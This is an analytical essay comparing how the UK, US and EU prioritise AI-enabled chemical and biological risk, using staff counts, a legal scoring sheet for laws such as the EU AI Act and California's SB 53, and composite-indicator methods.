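Britain has the best evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio*, a July 2025 job advertisement, describes a team of "around 20 people". The institute had about 250 staff a month later, so the central estimate of the team's share of staff is 20/250, or 8%.

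Both figures are round numbers. If "around 20" could mean anything from 15 to 25, and "around 250" anything from 225 to 275, the share could be anywhere from 5.5% (15/275) to 11.1% (25/225). Those extremes require the two figures to be wrong in opposite directions. If the errors are independent, relative errors of 25% and 10% combine to √(0.25² + 0.10²), or 27%, which gives a share of 8% plus or minus about 2 percentage points. This margin depends on a judgment about how imprecise "around" is, so it isn't a 95% confidence interval.

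The team's 20 members may not all be technical staff. The advertisement says that the team includes government experts, and the 2026 one mentions policy specialists and "talented generalists". If between half and all of the team counted as technical, it had between 11% and 22% of the institute's 90 technical staff. The team also covers chemistry. If biology took between half and nine-tenths of its time, about 4% to 7% of the institute's total staff time went to biological risk.

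The job board is a very weak cross-check. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute listed eight openings, one of which (12.5%) was in the chemical and biological team. Even if the eight were a random sample of the institute's jobs, the 95% confidence interval for the team's share would run from 0.3% to 53%. Reducing the margin of error to 5 percentage points would take about 170 openings. At least four of the eight were general invitations to express interest. Vacancies also measure growth and turnover, so a team with high turnover will look like a priority.

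The 8% figure is from the summer of 2025. The August advertisement said the team would "hugely scale" its evaluations and research over the next year, but one from June 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, still called the team "small". The share may have risen since that summer, and the institute's extra £120 million should change the total as well.

The number of EU evaluation staff working on CBRN is missing. The Commission's code of practice for advanced models names four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If the safety unit's 40 people were split equally among them, ten would work on CBRN. That's 7% of the AI Office, about the same as the British figure, but 25% of the safety unit, about three times the British figure. The unit is the better denominator because the British institute, unlike the AI Office, has no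 departments for robotics or health. But there is no evidence for an equal split, and Virkkunen said that the staff's technical backgrounds were "particularly in cybersecurity". The call for 2027 mentions CBRN as one of four specialties within one of ten kinds of technology specialist. The number could be well below ten, so a comparison should give the EU share only as a range and state the assumption behind it.

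### Hiring limits and borrowed laboratories

Staff numbers depend on whom a government can hire as well as on its priorities. In 2025 the AI Office advertised salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, and Transformer reported that some candidates took other jobs while waiting months for a decision. The Office hires only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. At least two of its staff moved to the British institute that year. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until December 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025) reported an appointment for the news service MLex. The vacancy is weak evidence that the Commission didn't care about AI safety, because the unit produced its code of practice during those 18 months.

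Britain pays more, with its chemical and biological team offering £65,000 to £145,000. At the top of that range, almost half is a "technical allowance" added to ordinary civil service pay. The institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, but this team requires Developed Vetting, the strictest common level of British security clearance, for which applicants need to have lived in Britain for at least five of the last ten years. This rule shrinks the pool of candidates for biology more than for most other subjects, so a small biology team might reflect the vetting rules more than the priority given to biology. Counting the posts on offer and measuring how long they stay empty would help to tell the two apart.

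Much of the relevant work also happens elsewhere. The British team does joint technical work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the UK Health Security Agency and the Ministry of Defence, and sometimes relies on outside laboratories for experiments. In the United States, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, announced a joint study in 2024 of how AI models help people with laboratory biology. The Los Alamos scientists would not appear in a headcount of CAISI. Companies do some of the work too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the data company Scale AI published a benchmark for chemical risk, called DualChem, through a partnership with the American center.

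Reorganizations can move people out of a count without changing what they do. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab began as a temporary team in DSIT and will be independent. Its head reports to the AI Security Institute's director and chief technology officer, according to DSIT's *Deputy Director, AI Biosecurity Lab*. If five biologists left the institute for the lab, the institute's headcount on biology would drop by a quarter, but the country would have as many people working on AI and biology as before. Similarly, the reported plan to move three senior American officials to the White House could cut the headcount of a center of 30 to 80 people by 4% to 10%.

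### Staff without reports or models

Records of completed evaluations are a useful check on headcounts because they show whether staff are testing models. DSIT's report says that the British institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. The American center's work is harder to track. Transformer reported that the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, though two people familiar with its work said that testing continued. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, and none from the American center.

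The American center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company had to take it offline, yet scoring the two bodies by those documents would give Britain two out of two and the United States zero. Companies decide whom to credit, and governments can keep results secret, so the zero is evidence about publicity and influence rather than testing. It's better to record for each model whether a body published its results, received credit from the developer, tested the model according to press reports, or left no public record of testing, and to note which risk each test covered. A gap between staff numbers and published tests is then worth investigating, since it might come from secrecy, idle staff or a lack of models to test.

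In 2026, the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from the newest American models, and the British institute had resumed testing models such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon by October 12, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A headcount would have missed this interruption, since the institute could have kept all its biologists on staff while they had no access to the most important models.

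## Measuring prominence by what the law requires

The British testers who lost access to the newest American models in 2026 had no legal right to that access, but the EU AI Office has one, at least on paper. The AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer that refuses to open its model for an evaluation, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. Nobody knows whether that rule would have helped against a ban by the American government, but a comparison of budgets or headcounts would leave it out.

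A statutory mandate is a duty or power written into law. It is usually harder to drop than a policy. President Trump canceled Biden's AI executive order with a signature, while repealing an act takes a vote of the legislature. Laws are also public and fairly precise, which makes them easier to code than strategy papers in some ways. But a law can name a risk without requiring anyone to act on it, and it can impose a duty that covers a risk it never mentions.

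### Policy intensity and a scoring sheet

Climate policy researchers have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Many early comparisons counted each country's climate policies, a measure called policy density, which treats a carbon tax of €5 a tonne the same as one of €100. *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output* (Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert, 2015) also measures policy intensity, roughly the effort and resources that go into each policy. It scores policies in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom on six points: objectives, scope, integration with other policies, budget, implementation and monitoring. Adding up these scores instead of counting policies means ten weak measures don't automatically outrank two strong ones.

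AI laws rarely contain anything as convenient as a price per tonne, but a coder can ask similar questions about them. This sheet covers one law and one risk:

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the risk named? | Nowhere | Only in a preamble or a linked code | In the text that sets the duties |
| Who must act? | Nobody | Government bodies, or companies that volunteer | AI developers |
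| What must they do? | Nothing specific | Publish and follow their own plan, or report | Assess the risk and reduce it |
| Who checks? | Nobody | An authority that receives reports or can sue | An authority or auditor that can examine the developer or its model |
| What is the penalty? | None | A fixed maximum sum | A fine that grows with revenue, or removal from the market |

The maximum is 10. The coder should copy the words that justify each answer so that someone else can dispute it. Verbs help the coder decide, since "shall" in a statute usually marks a duty and "may" a power that an authority doesn't have to use.

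The sheet does not score whether the law is in force, which the coder should record beside the total. If this were a sixth question, also worth up to 2 points, a perfectly designed bill with no chance of passing would get 10 out of 12. That is more than California's law on advanced AI, which is in force and would get 9, including 7 from the first five questions.

The points only rank the answers. Moving from 0 to 1 may matter more or less than moving from 1 to 2, so a law with 8 points isn't necessarily twice as strict as one with 4.

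### The EU's duty and its list of risks

The AI Act imposes the duty in Article 55, which doesn't mention weapons, and names the risk elsewhere. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* gives the article's text. Developers of these models "shall" test them, including with adversarial tests, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

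Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks among eight concerns that "international approaches" have identified, alongside hacking, models that copy themselves, bias and others. It refers to "the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered" for developing and using such weapons. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself. The Act orders companies to deal with systemic risks, and the recital makes it very hard to argue that CBRN isn't one. A coder who looked only at the articles would conclude that the Act ignores biological weapons, while one who searched the whole text for "biological" might conclude that it specifically orders companies to test for them.

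The Act gets 1 point for naming the risk, 2 for who must act, since the duty falls on developers, and 2 for what they must do. It gets 2 for checking and 2 for the penalty because the European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The total is 9 out of 10.

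The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more explicit about CBRN. Companies that sign it use their own process to look for systemic risks, but whatever that process finds, they must also consider "the specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4". CSET lists four of these, with CBRN first. For each risk, a company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, runs evaluations, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must complete the whole process at least once before putting the model on the market.

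### A voluntary code with a binding act behind it

No company has to sign the code, and Meta refused to in July 2025. If the coder treats it as a separate voluntary document, the code scores 6, with full marks for naming CBRN and for what signatories must do, 1 point each for being voluntary and for reporting to the AI Office, and none for penalties. If the coder treats it as part of the Act, the Act's score for naming rises from 1 to 2, which brings its total to 10.

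A good way to choose is to ask what happens to a company that ignores the code. Under Article 55, a developer that doesn't follow an approved code or a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". A developer that had never considered biological weapons would struggle to do that. Signing also has a legal effect, because the Commission takes commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. But under the code's own terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so the code doesn't settle what the law requires.

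The code is therefore much closer to law than a pledge with no statute behind it. It seems fairest to score the Act at 9 and note that the code could justify a 10. The same test should apply to other jurisdictions. A developer that stops cooperating with Britain's AI Security Institute loses some goodwill but breaks no law on AI testing.

### What the EU delayed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed part of the AI Act but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. It moved the main rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants and AI in medical devices, to December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirmed in November that the duties of general-purpose model developers had applied since August 2, 2025,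 and that the Commission had been able to fine them since August 2, 2026.

Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). A careful coder would therefore record whether a requirement is proposed, enacted, in force or enforceable. The EU's CBRN duties became enforceable for newer models in August 2026.

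The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies had received information requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies and concerned training data and copyright. The other covered safety and security, and its recipients are not public. Borak also links the timing to hacking incidents that involved AI models. None of this shows a particular interest in biology, so an analyst shouldn't count the requests as enforcement on CBRN.

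The Omnibus also shows why the sheet is worth filling in for several risks. It added a ban on AI systems for making non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, which applies from December 2, 2026. The ban is in the articles themselves, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover. The ban gets 10 points on the sheet and CBRN gets 9, although the maximum fine for breaking the ban is more than twice as large, at 7% of turnover compared with 3%. The points don't show the size of that difference, which is a reason to print the actual terms next to them. Prominence is relative, so the EU's 9 points for CBRN don't establish that CBRN is its top AI priority.

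### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, names the risk in its binding text, unlike the EU's Act. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a model's "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, if this could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must write, publish and follow a framework for how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

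California gets 2 points for naming the risk, 2 for who must act and 1 for each of the other questions, for a total of 7. A coder could reasonably give 2 for what companies must do, because a framework has to cover testing and safeguards. The score of 1 reflects that the company decides how much risk is too much, and the law mostly requires it to follow its own plan. The EU's code also lets companies write their own criteria, but the Commission can order a developer to do more. Two coders who disagree about this would give California 7 and 8, so a separate kappa for each question would be useful.

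The points understate the difference in penalties. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is about $300 million. California would have to prove 300 separate violations to reach that sum.

The two laws also cover different companies. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and has no revenue test for the basic duties. If developers find ways to reach the same abilities with less computing, both thresholds will catch fewer dangerous models, which would weaken the laws even if their text stayed the same.

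New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Like that law, it covers CBRN weapons. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also gets 7, since faster reporting earns no extra points on the sheet.

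Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, so Illinois's score for checking should rise from 1 to 2 that year.

### Whether state laws count for the United States

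As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires AI developers to assess CBRN risk. The United States therefore scores 0 or 7, depending on whether the measure includes California law.

There are good arguments for counting California's law in the national score. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in the state, and a company that writes a safety framework for California will probably use it for the same models everywhere. Weighting the score by population would miss this. California has about 12% of Americans, so its 7 points would become 0.8 for the country, as if the law protected only Californians.

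The argument against counting state laws is that prominence is about a particular government's priorities. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It would be odd to credit his administration with the kind of laws it was preparing to fight. An analyst who counts state laws also has to count those of EU member countries, including Italy, which passed its own AI law in September 2025.

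The most sensible solution is to treat California as a separate jurisdiction and report it beside the federal government. Claims about "Washington" would then use the federal score, and claims about the rules that American developers face would use the state score. A single score for "the United States" would be wrong for at least one of these two kinds of claim.

### Federal bills

Several bills could change the federal score, but none had become law by early December. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved Representative Jay Obernolte's H.R. 9363, which would write the American testing center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte proposed but withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the center could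 hire. Setting up a government body earns 1 point on the sheet for who must act, because a center with a secure legal basis can still depend on developers' consent.

Three other proposals would give the government more power. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they differ in other ways:

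- **FRONTIER Act:** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill includes the power to block models but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act:** This discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

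A law like Schiff's would get full marks for checking, and probably a higher total than California's. But any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Bills belong in a separate column from enacted laws, as in a count of documents. They are evidence of what some legislators want, and counting them as laws would mislead anyone who wants to know what companies must do now.

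A federal law could weaken the rules while raising the federal score. Roll Call describes an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would have overridden many state AI laws, while the three proposals above would leave stronger state laws in place. Suppose Congress passed an act worth 4 points that overrode the rules behind California's 7 points. The federal score would rise from 0 to 4, and a comparison that left out the states would show the United States becoming stricter.

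### Britain and the general weapons laws

Britain scores 0 on the sheet because it has no statute on frontier AI. In July 2024 the government announced plans to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but no such law has followed.

Making a biological weapon with AI is illegal in Britain, despite its score of 0. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, but AGORA's rules exclude it because it doesn't mention AI. American federal law has a similar crime with the same maximum. A generous coder could give each country up to 4 points, 2 for naming the risk and 2 for the penalty. The EU leaves most criminal law to its member countries, so it would gain nothing, and its lead over Britain could shrink from 9 points to 5.

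These laws, however, punish the person who makes the weapon, whether or not that person used a chatbot. A developer whose model explained to a stranger how to grow a pathogen hasn't made a weapon. British law on assisting crime generally requires the helper to intend the crime or believe that it will happen, which would be hard to show for a company whose model answers millions of questions a day. So the weapons laws give developers little reason to test a model before release.

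A workable rule is to score a general law only if it changes what an AI developer has to do, and to list other general laws as background. For example, if a British regulator used existing product safety law to require a developer to test a chatbot for biological risks, that law should be scored even though it doesn't mention AI.

### The scores side by side

Here are the scores for CBRN risk from AI models on December 5, 2026, with the EU's code left out:

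| Law | Named | Who acts | Duty | Checks | Penalty | Total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| US federal law | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Bills only |
| UK law | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No statute on frontier AI |

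The EU's lead over California depends only slightly on the weights. If naming the risk counted double, the EU would still lead by 10 to 9, and if it counted triple, the two would tie at 11. Someone who cares mainly about whether lawmakers had biological weapons in mind might accept triple weight, but someone concerned with what companies must do would probably give naming no weight, since a duty to assess all serious risks may protect people just as well as one that lists them.

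The gap between the EU and the two jurisdictions that scored zero is a much safer finding. It remains under any choice of weights, and a different rule about what counts would narrow it but not close it. Including California's law would bring the United States within 2 points of the EU, and including general weapons laws could bring Britain within 5.

### A study of 21 instruments

Covi Franklin's *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, the Effective Altruism Forum essay from April 2026, applied a similar method to many more risks. Franklin chose 21 prominent documents, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration, NIST's voluntary risk management framework and several companies' safety policies, and scored each on 29 risks in eight categories. A score of 0 means the document doesn't mention the risk, and a 1 means it mentions the risk only in a preamble or a statement of principle. A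 2 means it includes specific requirements or recommendations, and a 3 means audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body back them up.

With 21 documents and eight categories, there are 168 cells:

| Score | Meaning | Share of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 58% |
| 1 | Mentioned only | 30% |
| 2 | Specific provisions | 10% |
| 3 | Provisions with enforcement | 2% |

In nearly nine cells out of ten, the document did not mention the risk or had no operative wording on it. The 2% is about three cells, almost all of them from the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. "Security & Conflict", the category closest to biological weapons, averaged 0.73, the third highest of the eight categories. "Economic & Systemic" risks had the lowest average, 0.30.

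The finding that much AI governance acknowledges risks without imposing obligations is plausible, and it fits the AI Act, which names CBRN in a recital. But the 88% is a weak measure of how well governments cover these risks. Franklin picked the documents for prominence, geographic diversity and relevance to frontier AI, so they aren't a representative sample of all AI law. Each document counts equally, whether it is a binding regulation, a company policy or a diplomatic statement that nobody intended to be enforceable. Adding ten more declarations with no operative provisions would raise the share from 88% to 92% without changing any country's law. A strict new law that dealt thoroughly with one category and ignored the other seven would leave the share at about 88%.

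Using the strongest binding instrument for each risk in each jurisdiction would be more informative. For example, the Digital Services Act doesn't mention biological weapons, but that doesn't make people in the EU any less protected from them.

Franklin scored everything alone, so there is no measure of agreement between coders, although the published excerpts and reasons let others rescore the documents. Category scores are averages such as 0.5 or 1.3, so sorting them into four whole numbers must have involved some rounding. The shares in the table imply an overall average of 0.56, but the eight category averages imply 0.63, so some cells marked "not addressed" probably contain a mention or two. Franklin also notes that a 3 reflects what a document is meant to do, not whether it works.

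The rubric also uses a single score for whether a law names a risk and whether it imposes a duty. A risk that appears only in a preamble gets at most 1, even if a binding article elsewhere in the same law covers it. This may help explain why the AI Act gets 0.5 for "Security & Conflict" in Franklin's study, while the voluntary policies of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both get 2.3. That category is broader than CBRN, so the 0.5 doesn't contradict the Act's 9 out of 10 on the sheet.

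Franklin treated all company policies as voluntary, so none got a 3 for anything. That is no longer quite right in California, where SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its own published framework. A company's promise to test for biological misuse can now be enforceable there. A coder who scored Anthropic's policy and California's law as separate documents would miss this, because the policy sets out the specific tests and the statute sets the penalty for skipping them.

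## Combining the measures to check a claim about priorities

The table below ranks the three jurisdictions on all four measures as of December 5, 2026, to check the claim that Britain gives AI-enabled biological risk more weight than the United States or the EU does. A rank of 1 means the most prominence, and the notes give the evidence for each rank.

| Measure | United Kingdom | United States | EU |
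|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI policy text | No rank: no comparable count | No rank: 16% of federal documents, but in a category much broader than biology | No rank: no comparable count |
| Testing budget relative to GDP | 1: firm total, with biology's part estimated from staff | 2: firm total, with biology's part unknown | No rank: no separate budget line |
| Staff who test for chemical and biological risk | 1: about 20 people, from a 2025 job advertisement | 2 or 3: a few dozen technical staff in all, an indirect estimate | 2 or 3: about 40 people in the whole safety unit |
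| Binding law | Joint 2: zero points, easy to verify | Joint 2: zero points for federal law, easy to verify | 1: nine points, for CBRN and not biology alone |

The budget row assumes that the British chemical and biological team's share of the budget equals its share of staff, about 8%. The team would then cost £5.3 million a year, or £1.76 per £1 million of GDP, compared with 32 cents per $1 million of GDP for the entire American center. Britain would therefore lead even if the American center spent its whole budget on biology.

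The staff row is less certain. Britain would lose first place if half of the EU's safety unit, or most of the American center's technical staff, worked on chemical and biological risk. Both seem unlikely, since each body also covers cyberattacks and other subjects. In the law row, counting California's act would raise the United States to second place and leave Britain last.

Britain ranks higher than the EU on resources but lower on binding law. Reid (2026) drew much the same contrast in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calling the British institute the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating advanced models and the EU a strong regulator.

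### Putting the scores on one scale

Naming a single winner across several measures requires a composite indicator, which combines them into one number. The 2008 *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, from the OECD and the European Commission, describes how to choose the measures, put them on a common scale, weight them, add them up and test the result. It cites a review that found more than 160 composite indicators.

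Pounds, people and legal points have no common unit, so the analyst has to convert them first, a step called normalization. Suppose Britain spends 100 on testing, the EU 30 and the United States 10. Three common methods turn these invented figures into different scores:

| Method | Britain | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the leader's figure | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Min-max: (figure − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | 1 | 0.22 | 0 |
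| Ranks, spaced evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

Ranks discard the size of the gaps, so the EU would get 0.50 whether it spent 11 or 99. Min-max scaling gives the lowest spender a zero even though it spends something. Dividing by the highest figure preserves the ratios, but if that figure is extreme, it pushes every other score toward zero.

### How the weights decide the winner

Now add law, where the EU scores 1 and the other two score 0. Let *w* be the weight on resources and 1 − *w* the weight on law. Using the scores from dividing by the leader:

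Britain = 1 × *w* + 0 × (1 − *w*) = *w*

EU = 0.3 × *w* + 1 × (1 − *w*) = 1 − 0.7*w*

Britain leads when *w* is greater than 1 − 0.7*w*, which means that *w* must exceed 1/1.7, or about 59%.

| Weight on resources | Britain | EU | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.72 | EU |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.65 | EU |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.58 | Britain |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.51 | Britain |

That threshold depends on the normalization method. It is 56% with min-max and 67% with ranks, so at a weight of 60% Britain wins under two of the three methods and loses under the third.

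Adding a country can also change the order of the countries already in the index, an effect known as rank reversal. With min-max scores and a 55% weight on resources, an index covering only Britain and the EU gives the EU, the lower spender, a resource score of 0, and Britain leads by 0.55 to 0.45. Adding the United States, which spends even less, raises the EU's resource score to 0.22 and its total to 0.57. The EU now ranks above Britain, although neither has changed its spending or its laws. Dividing by the highest value instead of using min-max scores avoids the reversal here, but adding a country with a far larger budget than Britain's would cause it again.

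Using equal weights doesn't avoid these choices. Suppose the analyst averages three measures, budget, staff and law, and the EU scores 0.3 on both budget and staff. Britain then scores 0.67 overall and the EU 0.53. If the analyst instead merges budget and staff into one resource score and averages that with law, the EU scores 0.65 and Britain 0.50. Both methods weight their inputs equally, but the three-way average gives resources two-thirds of the total weight. Budget and staff overlap heavily because the budget pays the staff, so merging them makes more sense.

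Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, recommend considering the trade-offs that weights create when setting them. With 60% of the weight on resources and 40% on law, going from no law to a binding one adds 0.4 to a country's total, and so does two-thirds of Britain's testing budget. The index therefore treats a binding law as worth about £44 million a year of testing. At equal weights the figure is £66 million, and few people who would accept a 60/40 split would defend either amount.

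Adding scores also lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. An analyst who thinks no testing budget can replace a legal duty might multiply the scores instead, as resources^*w* × law^(1−*w*). Britain's total is then 0 at any weight below 100%, because its law score is 0. With *w* at 60%, the EU scores 0.49 and ranks first, reversing the result of the additive index.

### The case for an index and the case for a profile

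The European Commission and the OECD list several advantages of composite indicators. The public can interpret one number more easily than a dozen, and can follow it from year to year. A single number also attracts press coverage, which gives officials a reason to explain a fall in the score. They also quote the United Nations, whose Human Development Index is probably the best-known composite, as saying that poor data is "an argument for improving the data, not abandoning the index".

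Critics object mainly to the weights. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2012) uses "mashup index" for a composite whose producer can freely set an unusually large number of "moving parts", because its design has little or no basis in theory or established practice. He contrasts it with a "dashboard" that reports each component separately. In Oxfam's *Guest Blog*, writing about a United Nations poverty index, he compared combining the dimensions of poverty to adding apples and oranges without knowing their relative price. He argued that measures of household consumption can use market prices as weights, but no theory supplies weights for the different dimensions of poverty.

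An index of AI policy would have the same problem, because there are no market prices for weighing a government's virologists against its statutes. The handbook describes weights as "essentially value judgements" and doesn't try to settle whether composites are good or bad. It recommends transparency and results that readers can break down into their components.

In its own example, Finland and Japan have similar overall scores on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, 74 and 70. But Japan scores 100 on patents to Finland's 19, while Finland scores 86 on internet use to Japan's 21. A minister in either country would need the separate scores to decide what to improve.

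A profile has a weakness too, because people can quote only the row that suits them. An index also allows selective presentation, since its producer can pick the weights. With three jurisdictions and four measures, the whole profile fits in a small table, so an index saves the reader little time. An index is much more useful for following 50 countries over ten years.

For an index of that kind, Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, propose that people first agree on the minimum and maximum weight each component could reasonably have. The analyst then tests whether the ranking holds across that range. In the invented example, the EU leads throughout if the agreed range for the weight on resources is 40% to 55%, and Britain leads throughout if it is 60% to 75%. If the agreed range is 45% to 70%, the leader changes within it, so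 the index doesn't support either ranking.

### When a low score may mean secrecy

Four of the twelve cells in the opening table have no rank, and whether Britain leads depends on how one of them is treated. The usual remedies are to drop the incomplete rows or to fill the gaps with estimates. Dropping the rows leaves only staff and law, where Britain and the EU tie with an average rank of 1.75, counting each shared or uncertain second place as 2.5. If we instead keep the budget row and assume that the EU comes last in it, Britain leads with an average of 1.5 to the EU's 2.2.

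Most methods of filling gaps assume that the missing values follow the same pattern as the known ones. This assumption fails when the value itself causes the gap, as when people with high incomes are less likely to report them. The European Commission and the OECD note that no statistical test can detect this. They also quote the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Donald Rubin, who called filling in missing data "both seductive and dangerous" because it can make people feel that their data are complete.

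Work on biological weapons probably has this problem, because a government that does more sensitive work has more to keep secret. Governments also differ in how much they disclose. Britain's testing institute published biological results in December 2025. One result, reported in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, was that non-experts using AI models were almost five times as likely as people using only the internet to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus. The American center stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026. The U.S. Intelligence Community's (2026) public threat assessment offers policymakers additional information in a classified setting. Britain also withholds some information. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says that some "highly sensitive areas" do not appear in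 the register.

The coder should therefore record why a cell is low or empty:

- **Absent:** there is good evidence that nothing exists. Britain's zero for law belongs here, because statutes are public.
- **Secret:** something exists, but the government doesn't publish the figure. American work on biology outside the testing center probably belongs here.
- **Uncounted:** the activity is public but nobody has separated it out, as with the EU AI Office's budget.

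For secret and uncounted work, a pair of bounds is more honest than an estimate:

Lowest share = known biology staff / all staff

Highest share = (known biology staff + staff whose work is unknown) / all staff

Suppose two countries each have 100 people testing AI models:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff whose work is public | 60 | 90 |
| Of those, staff working on biology | 6 | 9 |
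| Staff whose work is unknown | 40 | 10 |
| Biology's share of the public staff | 10% | 10% |
| Lowest and highest share of all staff | 6% to 46% | 9% to 19% |

Based on the public figures, A appears to be tied, but it could be well ahead or slightly behind. If between 5% and 30% of the staff at A whose area is unknown are assigned to biology, A's range narrows to between 8% and 18%. Readers who doubt this assumption can substitute their own.

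Analysts can also estimate how much secret work it would take to reverse a ranking. Britain's £1.76 for every £1 million of GDP is equivalent to about $55 million a year in the much larger American economy. The American testing center could supply at most $10 million of that, so other agencies would have to spend at least another $45 million on testing AI models for chemical and biological misuse. That is less than 0.001% of federal spending, and the Energy and Defense Departments could easily spend it without anyone outside noticing. But Britain would also have unpublished work to add. The implementation report for the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) lists £580 million for the defense laboratory at Porton Down but does not show how much, if any, is for work on AI. Britain's first place on budgets therefore applies only to published spending.

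### A procedure for checking the claim

The same four steps work for most claims about government priorities:

1. Restate the claim so that it names an actor, a risk, a comparison, a date and a measure.
2. Write down the counting rules before looking at the figures.
3. Look for the measure most likely to contradict the claim, and report what it shows.
4. State the range of results and the assumptions behind each end of it.

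The claim "Britain gives AI biological risk more weight than the United States or the European Union does" specifies the jurisdictions and the risk, but not a date or measure. One testable version is "In the 2025/26 financial year, Britain spent more, relative to GDP, on testing AI models for chemical and biological misuse than the US federal government or the EU institutions did." This version includes chemical misuse because the British team covers both subjects.

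The rules here could include every public body that tests models, count money that legislatures or ministries have actually allocated, and leave out gifts from companies. Stating the date already excludes Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab from 2025/26, because Britain announced it only in October 2026.

It's hard to write neutral rules after seeing the figures, and anyone who follows AI policy has seen some of them. An analyst who knows about the British lab might be tempted by a rule that counts all AI tools for fighting disease. A colleague who doesn't know the figures could write the rules instead. The analyst could also apply each proposed rule to the country they expect to rank lower and check whether it still seems fair.

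### Evidence against the claim

Law is the obvious place to look for evidence against a claim about priorities. Britain's July 2026 implementation report says that over the next year the government will "scope options to legislate", including on dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities. It will also decide whether to give a statutory footing to its guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which can be used to make dangerous pathogens. By the government's own account, then, binding rules are not yet in place.

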